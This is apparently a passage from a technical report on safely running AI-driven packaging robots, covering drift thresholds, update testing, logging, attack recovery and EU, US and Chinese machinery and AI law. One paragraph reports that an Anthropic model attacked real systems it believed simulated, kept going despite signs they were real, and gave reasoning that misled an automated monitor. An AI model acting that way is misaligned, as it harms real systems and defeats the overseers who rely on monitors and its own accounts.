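Test results apply to the cell as it was during the tests. Suppose the supplier switches to a glossier film in October, just as low afternoon sun starts to reach the cart. The robot is unchanged, but its cameras now pick up reflections that were missing from the demonstrations, and it grips more trays off-centre. Each early sign of such drift may look harmless when it happens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several, including repeated replanning, slower tasks, weaker grasps and more frequent human corrections.

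A threshold has to separate drift from chance. At 90 trays an hour and a 2 percent failure rate, an eight-hour shift has 720 trays and about 14 failures. Chance alone would produce 26 or more failures in fewer than one shift in 250. If the failure rate doubled to 4 percent, about three shifts in four would reach 26. The plant could therefore slow the robot and look for the cause at 26 failures in a shift, and switch back to ordinary automation at 40. Safety events need much stricter limits, and one unexplained contact with a person should be enough to take the robot out of use.

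The PLC should do the counting, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 judged task progress correctly in only 57.4 percent of cases, even though it did better than the models they compared it with.

In the packaging cell, returning to ordinary automation could mean that the PLC runs at a fixed 12 cycles a minute without the supervisor and the operator loads trays by hand. This works only if the staff practise it and the plant keeps the necessary equipment. Each threshold also needs a named person who must respond and a deadline for doing so. Before the agent takes over again, that person should confirm that someone has found and fixed the cause, since the failures may have stopped only because the sun went down.

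### Which changes require new tests

Changes to software are easy to recognise as a reason for testing. Changes to the room or the product are easier to overlook.

| Change | What to test again before normal use |
|---|---|
| New version of the VLA model | All five stages, including the robot's top speed |
| New language model in the supervisor | Speed requests on real controllers with a simulated plant, including requests that the PLC must refuse |
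| Heavier trays or a new gripper | Stopping time, contact force and separation distance |
| Moved or recalibrated camera | Tray placement in the empty cell, then any detection of people that uses the camera |
| New film, tray material or lamp | Gripping and placement, at the times of day when the light differs most |
| Changed network or remote server | Longest delay, and what the robot does when the connection fails |
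| New task or a new group of users | The hazard analysis, then whichever tests it affects |

If a supplier hosts the language model, the contract should require notice of any replacement and let the plant stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Models that keep learning during production are harder to manage because there is no fixed version to test. A plant can avoid this by collecting data during production and retraining the model separately.

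### One update for sixty robots

Suppose a company runs version 7 of a VLA model on 60 packaging robots at three plants. The supplier offers version 8, retrained to handle transparent trays, and reports that task success rises from 98 to 99 percent.

An engineer checks the digital signature, stores a copy of version 7 and finds out what has changed. The arm, gripper and safety controller are the same, so the calculated separation distance should still be valid, but the earlier tests of how the model moves the arm no longer apply.

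The team runs both versions through the same 10,000 simulated loads. Version 8 completes 9,900 of them and version 7 completes 9,800. But in 500 of the simulations, someone is crouching behind the cart. Version 8 swings the arm over the person 60 times in those simulations, compared with 5 times for version 7. The team rejects the update despite its higher completion rate.

The supplier corrects the model, and version 8.1 passes both the simulation and the test with real controllers. One robot then loads trays overnight in a closed cell, and engineers measure its top speed and stopping time there. The next day they move a dummy towards it 300 times. If the robot stops in time in all 300 trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in no more than 1 percent of such approaches.

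That robot then works two shifts a day for ten days, a total of 160 hours. Six more robots then run for the same period, a total of 960 hours, with two at each plant because the lighting and products differ. Under version 7, the safety channel stopped a robot about once every 100 hours, so the team expects about ten stops from the six robots. The team decides beforehand to halt the update if there are 17 or more. If the stop rate were unchanged, chance would produce that many in about one trial in 50, compared with about seven in ten if the new version doubled the rate.

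If all goes well, version 8.1 now has 1,120 hours in production. Even if no one was injured in those hours, that rules out only injury rates above about one per 370 hours, so the other 53 robots will rely on their safety channels as much as before. The company updates them one plant at a time and makes sure that the supplier's server can't send the new version to all of them at once.

### Logs, near misses and investigations

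If a robot arm hits someone, investigators need a log of what the sensors reported, what the agent proposed, what the command gate allowed and what the motors did. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds the software versions, the hardware configuration, the task and every human intervention to this list. The plant can save the camera images from the minute before each stop and delete the rest, which limits how much it keeps about workers. A separate computer that the agent can't write to should store the log.

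The clocks on the robot and its sensors have to agree, or their logs can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the robot's log shows the arm starting to move at 7.2 seconds past the minute, and the laser scanner's log shows the operator entering at 7.5 seconds. She seems to have walked into a moving arm. But if the scanner's clock is half a second fast, she entered at 7.0 seconds, and the arm started moving towards her when she was already there.

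An agent's written explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own account. By then it had rerun the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when there were clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's reasoning had also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which would have missed the incident.

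Investigators can run a similar test on a robot by feeding the saved images back into the same version of the model, with and without the reflection on the film, to see whether the proposed movement changes. They should use a disconnected rig and repeat the test many times if the model's output varies. To make this possible, the plant must keep every version of the model it has used, along with its settings.

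Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they give earlier warning. But the most serious kind may leave no trace in the robot's own log. If a detector misses a person and the arm happens to pass behind them, the log records the tray as handled normally. The plant can look for such cases by comparing the detector's record with the laser scanner's, and by making it easy for workers to report them without blame. A month without reports may mean that the cell is safe, that the robot hardly ran, or that nobody reported what happened.

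After an accident, the plant should make the area safe and preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the robot. The investigation should look beyond the component that failed last. If a robot arm hit someone after its model misread a reflection, the causes may include a change of film, the failure to retest the robot afterwards and a production target that left no time for retesting.

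### Recovery after an attack

After an attack, the plant's operators have to assume that anything the attacker could reach may be false, including the logs. They should disconnect the affected equipment, bring it to a safe state and copy the evidence before wiping anything. They also need to investigate the period before anyone noticed the attack, because a backup made after the attacker got in is no help. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 test runs, missed an incident from January 2026, and the company later searched about 481 million records.

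Engineers first reload the safety controllers' programs from a copy that has never been on the network, then measure the stopping times. Next they restore the PLC and issue new keys and passwords. The cell can then run again without the agent, with the operator loading trays by hand.

After a break-in, the plant should restore the agent last. It deletes the agent's stored notes, compares the model files with their recorded fingerprints, and repeats the tests from the empty cell onwards. If the attacker could also have altered the training data, matching fingerprints are not enough, and the plant needs a version trained before the break-in or a newly trained one.

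## Meeting the standards and the law

A company also needs its test results and stopping times when an inspector asks whether a cell is legal. Laws are binding and mostly state aims, for example that a fault in a control system must not endanger anyone. Standards supply methods and numbers. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it is often the simplest way to show that a machine meets the law. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is also voluntary, as is IEC 62443 unless a contract or law requires it.

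### Who must show what

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It puts most duties on the manufacturer, and several companies involved in the packaging cell could count as the manufacturer.

A company that sells a finished tray-loading robot assesses the robot's hazards, writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. It must keep the documents for at least ten years. A bare arm, which can't do a job until someone adds a gripper and a task, is partly completed machinery. A company that sells one supplies assembly instructions and a declaration that the arm meets the relevant requirements.

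The regulation defines machinery as parts joined for a specific application, and partly completed machinery as something that others will build into a machine. A general-purpose humanoid fits neither definition well, because it can do unrelated tasks such as folding boxes and loading trays, and nobody builds it into another machine. Its maker will probably have to list and assess the tasks it is meant for, which limits how freely the owner can give it new ones.

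The integrator connects the robot to the sealing machine. If the two work as one unit, they count as a new machine, and the integrator is its manufacturer. The integrator has to assess hazards that neither supplier could find alone, such as a "tray loaded" signal that starts the press while someone is inside. A plant that connects the machines for its own use has the same duties.

Employers' other duties come from separate workplace safety laws. EU directives require them to choose suitable equipment, maintain it, train people to use it, and consult workers about how new technology will affect their safety.

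The supplier of a VLA model that only loads trays generally has no duties under the Machinery Regulation, because the robot maker is responsible for the whole robot. But if the supplier separately sells software meant to protect people, such as a person detector, that software can be a safety component, which gives the supplier a manufacturer's duties. A robot maker that buys its model should use the contract to obtain the evidence it will need, including the origin of the training data, the model's longest delay and notice of every change.

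Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of their work also becomes its manufacturer. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the original maker did not plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. Dealing with that hazard or risk must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength.

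If the robot maker had planned for updates, moving the 60 packaging robots to version 8.1 would not be a substantial modification. But if the plant retrained the model so that the robot could also clear jams, and then had to wire a second light curtain into the safety controller, the plant would have to assess the robot as if it were the manufacturer.

### What ISO 10218 covers

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators. The 2011 edition required safety-related controls in general to meet performance level d with a redundant design, unless a risk assessment justified a different requirement. The 2025 edition instead names individual safety functions, such as the emergency stop and speed monitoring, and states what each must achieve. A buyer can therefore ask for a list of every function and its performance level, and check whether any are missing.

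The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots with an arm that weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. Their safety functions can meet lower levels because these robots can do less harm. All other robots are in Class II, including the one in the packaging cell, which moves at 1.0 m/s.

An arm's maker can show that the arm reliably limits its force and speed, but not that it is safe to work beside, because only a complete application can qualify as collaborative. The integrator then has to show that those limits protect people in the specific application, including the gripper, the trays it carries and the machine next to the arm.

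The standard covers cybersecurity only where an attack could affect safety. It covers an attack that raises the arm's speed limit, for example, but not the theft of production figures.

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, when national standards bodies comment on the text. It is likely to be published in about 2028. Until then, makers can combine ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, with ISO 13849 for the safety functions and the relevant parts of ISO 10218 for the arms.

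The Machinery Regulation applies whether or not the standard is ready, and it requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. If the state of the art makes one of the Regulation's objectives unreachable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A maker of humanoid robots could rely on this provision, but the argument is weak where a wheeled base or an exclusion zone would protect people.

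### AI inside a safety function

ISO 10218 has no method for grading a learned model. The closest international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts uses of AI into levels by how directly they affect a safety function. The right-hand column applies these levels to the packaging cell.

| Level | What the AI does | In the packaging cell |
|---|---|---|
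| A | Works inside a safety-related system | A learned detector that stops the robot when someone comes close |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system but does not run in it | A language model that drafts the safety controller's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The VLA model, which makes the safety channel act more often if it drives towards people |
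| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on it | An assistant that only reads stored jam counts |

The report also sorts the AI technology into three classes. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that make up for the gaps. In Class III, nobody has identified such methods. These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218, which use the same numerals.

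A large neural network that detects people is level A and at best Class II, so it needs the most evidence. The safety case is much easier if the same network is moved to level C and a laser scanner provides the protection. In the two-processor camera system by Huang and colleagues, the language model that helped write the checks would be level B and the person detector would be level A.

A technical report contains guidance and no requirements, so a certificate of "compliance with TR 5469" would mean little. The successor to TR 5469, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. A buyer whose supplier cites the series should ask which part and which version, because a draft can still change.

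### When an outside body must assess the machine

Most makers assess their own machinery. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists exceptions, and Part B of that list includes devices that detect people, such as light curtains, and logic units that ensure safety functions. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has formally listed as a way to meet the law, and those standards cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

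Products in Part A always require a notified body. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such safety systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the safety system. The body can examine a sample of the product, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check a single machine.

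The packaging robot falls outside Part A if a conventional laser scanner and safety controller protect people and the VLA model only loads trays, but it may fall within Part A if a learned detector controls when the arm stops. A maker therefore has a legal as well as an engineering reason to keep learned models out of the safety channel.

Annex III contains the requirements for the machine itself, and several of them affect agents:

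- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard.
- The machine must record interventions in its software, and its log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- Designers must avoid work that makes people monitor a machine with lengthy concentration.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must also not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Where relevant, they must tell operators what they are going to do and why. Their software-based safety systems must keep data about safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation allows this recording only to show authorities that the machine complies, so workers can argue that the same data should not be used to time their breaks.

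The standards that support these requirements are late. In April, reviewers were still checking about 670 existing standards against the new law, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to list some with restrictions, particularly where they do not cover AI. A maker who follows a listed robot standard may therefore still have to show separately that a learned safety function meets the law.

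EN 50742, the planned standard on protecting machinery against tampering, was due in October 2026, three months before the law applies. The Commission said in April, according to meeting minutes, that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity requirements. The same minutes record that France objected to the draft revision of ISO 12100 because it would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France considers such alternatives incompatible with the regulation's rules on physical guards, so companies planning cells without fences should follow the outcome.

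Machines already on the EU market before 20 January 2027 can stay there under the old directive. The law that applies to each machine depends on when its maker first supplies it, so two identical robots can fall under different laws if one is delivered in December 2026 and the other in February 2027.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or it could also cover models that stay fixed after training, as most models in machinery do. The interpretation determines whether a person detector that no longer learns needs assessment by a notified body, and whether the robot must keep a record of its safety decisions.

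The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) opens with explanatory notes, called recitals, that contain support for both readings. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, which favours the narrow reading, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, so it does not clearly fit the exclusion. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A fixed network depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

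Under Recital 32, makers should consider risks from an "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its lifecycle. That wording suggests change after the sale and is probably the best textual support for the narrow reading.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading. It says the law applies to what a system can do because of its training, whenever that training took place, and that even models frozen after training would generally be covered. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers from this interpretation, but its point about unpredictability is sound, because a detector that misses crouching people is equally dangerous whether or not it continues to learn.

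In September 2025, four associations of machinery makers asked the Commission for more time. Their paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), calls the meaning of the AI categories a particular concern because it affects how engineers design a machine's control system from the start. The associations wanted outside assessment of AI to begin at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the regulation had settled what the categories mean.

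The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that Annex I is already clear and that a delay tied to an unfinished guide could last indefinitely. It also pointed out that notified bodies can gain approval for AI work before harmonised standards exist. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that by early 2026 the associations had dropped the AI request without giving a reason and were asking only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

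The unions were right to oppose an open-ended delay, but the text is less clear than they suggest. A subgroup for the Commission's guide is working on AI, though the guide will not be binding, so a court may have to decide what the text means. Under the narrow reading, even a detector that its supplier retrains and reinstalls on every robot each month would not count as self-evolving, because each version stays fixed between updates. A maker whose learned model performs a safety function should therefore plan for an assessment by a notified body, because an unnecessary assessment would probably cost less than redesigning a robot after an authority has rejected it.

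### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including AI used as a safety component in a product. A learned anti-collision system on a forklift could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that the maker might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. Makers would have had to reconcile two sets of documents about the same brakes and cameras, with no obvious safety benefit for people near the forklift.

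The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed this overlap. The European Parliament backed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a type of law that the Commission adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

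The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. It has to reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. EUROGIP described it as still pending in August 2026. Until the EU lists standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those listed under the AI Act to show they meet the new requirements.

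The unions object that workers lose protection in the meantime. In an article on the website Social Europe, the ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

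The dates weaken part of this objection. The AI Act's rules for AI in products were due to apply in August 2027. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that remain under those rules, and replacement rules for machinery are due by the same day. Workers near machinery therefore wait a year longer than originally planned because of the general postponement, not because machinery was moved out of those rules. If the Commission misses its deadline, the move will create a gap.

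The Machinery Regulation also provides more protection in the meantime than the ETUC suggests when it says the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, a self-evolving safety system needs outside assessment and must record its decisions. The disputed definition of "self-evolving" could matter more to the driver of the imagined forklift than the 2028 deadline, because the law may not require such a record if the forklift's detector is a fixed model and the narrow reading prevails.

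The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brakes. The current text does not exclude them, because it covers both AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people and AI whose failure endangers them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, the packaging cell's supervisor could be a safety component if a bad speed request could injure someone, but probably would not be if the PLC reliably rejects such requests.

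A safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to also has to undergo third-party assessment. Many companies assumed that this excluded products they assess themselves. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines cast doubt on this assumption, because their test is whether a product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny". The final wording of the guidelines will affect how many machines the delegated act covers.

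The AI Act requires employers who use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it and to inform workers and their representatives before using it. These duties no longer apply to machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reflect them. The existing duty to consult workers about new technology partly overlaps with them. The AI Act still applies directly to systems that allocate work according to personal traits or monitor workers' performance, so a plant that reassigns people based on a fatigue score could come under its high-risk rules from 2 December 2027.

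### The United States and China

American law puts the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no regulation specifically for robots and applies general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power. The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for a whole machine, so no outside body has to assess a learned safety function before sale. Makers instead have to consider lawsuits after an accident.

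The lockout rule exempts minor work during normal production, such as clearing a jam, if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. An employer who relies on this exception for a robot that jams often, such as twice an hour, must be able to show that those measures work.

The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the trade association A3. The standard is voluntary, but a plant that ignores it takes a legal risk, because OSHA can cite an industry standard as evidence that employers should have recognised a hazard.

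China also combines general workplace law with technical standards. Its Work Safety Law forbids employers from disabling protective equipment or falsifying its data. The national robot safety standards in the GB 11291 series are based on older editions of ISO 10218, so a robot that meets the Chinese standards may not meet the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a standards framework for humanoids and other embodied systems. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics, and the others range from computing and components to complete robots and their uses. The framework is mainly a plan for standards that committees still have to write, and it does not set a stopping distance or a performance level. A buyer should ask which published standard a Chinese robot meets, because conformity with the framework alone would not show how well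 its brakes work.

### Duties and dates

| Duty | Responsible party | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Protect workers from recognised serious hazards, guard machines and lock off power (US) | Employer | In force |
| Provide suitable equipment and training, and consult workers on new technology (EU) | Employer | In force |
| Keep protective equipment working and its data honest (China) | Employer | In force |
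| Report security flaws that attackers are using, under the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Maker of the connected robot or software | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Assess the complete machine, document it and attach the CE marking (EU) | Maker of a finished robot, integrator of a cell, or anyone who substantially modifies either at work | From 20 January 2027 |
| Supply assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation (EU) | Maker of a bare robot arm | From 20 January 2027 |
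| Have a notified body assess self-evolving safety systems (EU) | Supplier of a separately sold component, or maker of a machine with the system built in | From 20 January 2027 |
| Meet the AI Act's rules for systems that manage or monitor workers (EU) | Supplier of the system and employer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the remaining cybersecurity rules of the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Maker of the connected robot or software | From 11 December 2027 |
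| Write the AI requirements for machinery into law (EU) | European Commission | In time to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Meet those requirements (EU) | Manufacturer of the machine or safety component | By 2 August 2028 |
| Follow ISO 25785-1 for balancing robots (voluntary) | Robot maker | Publication likely in about 2028 |
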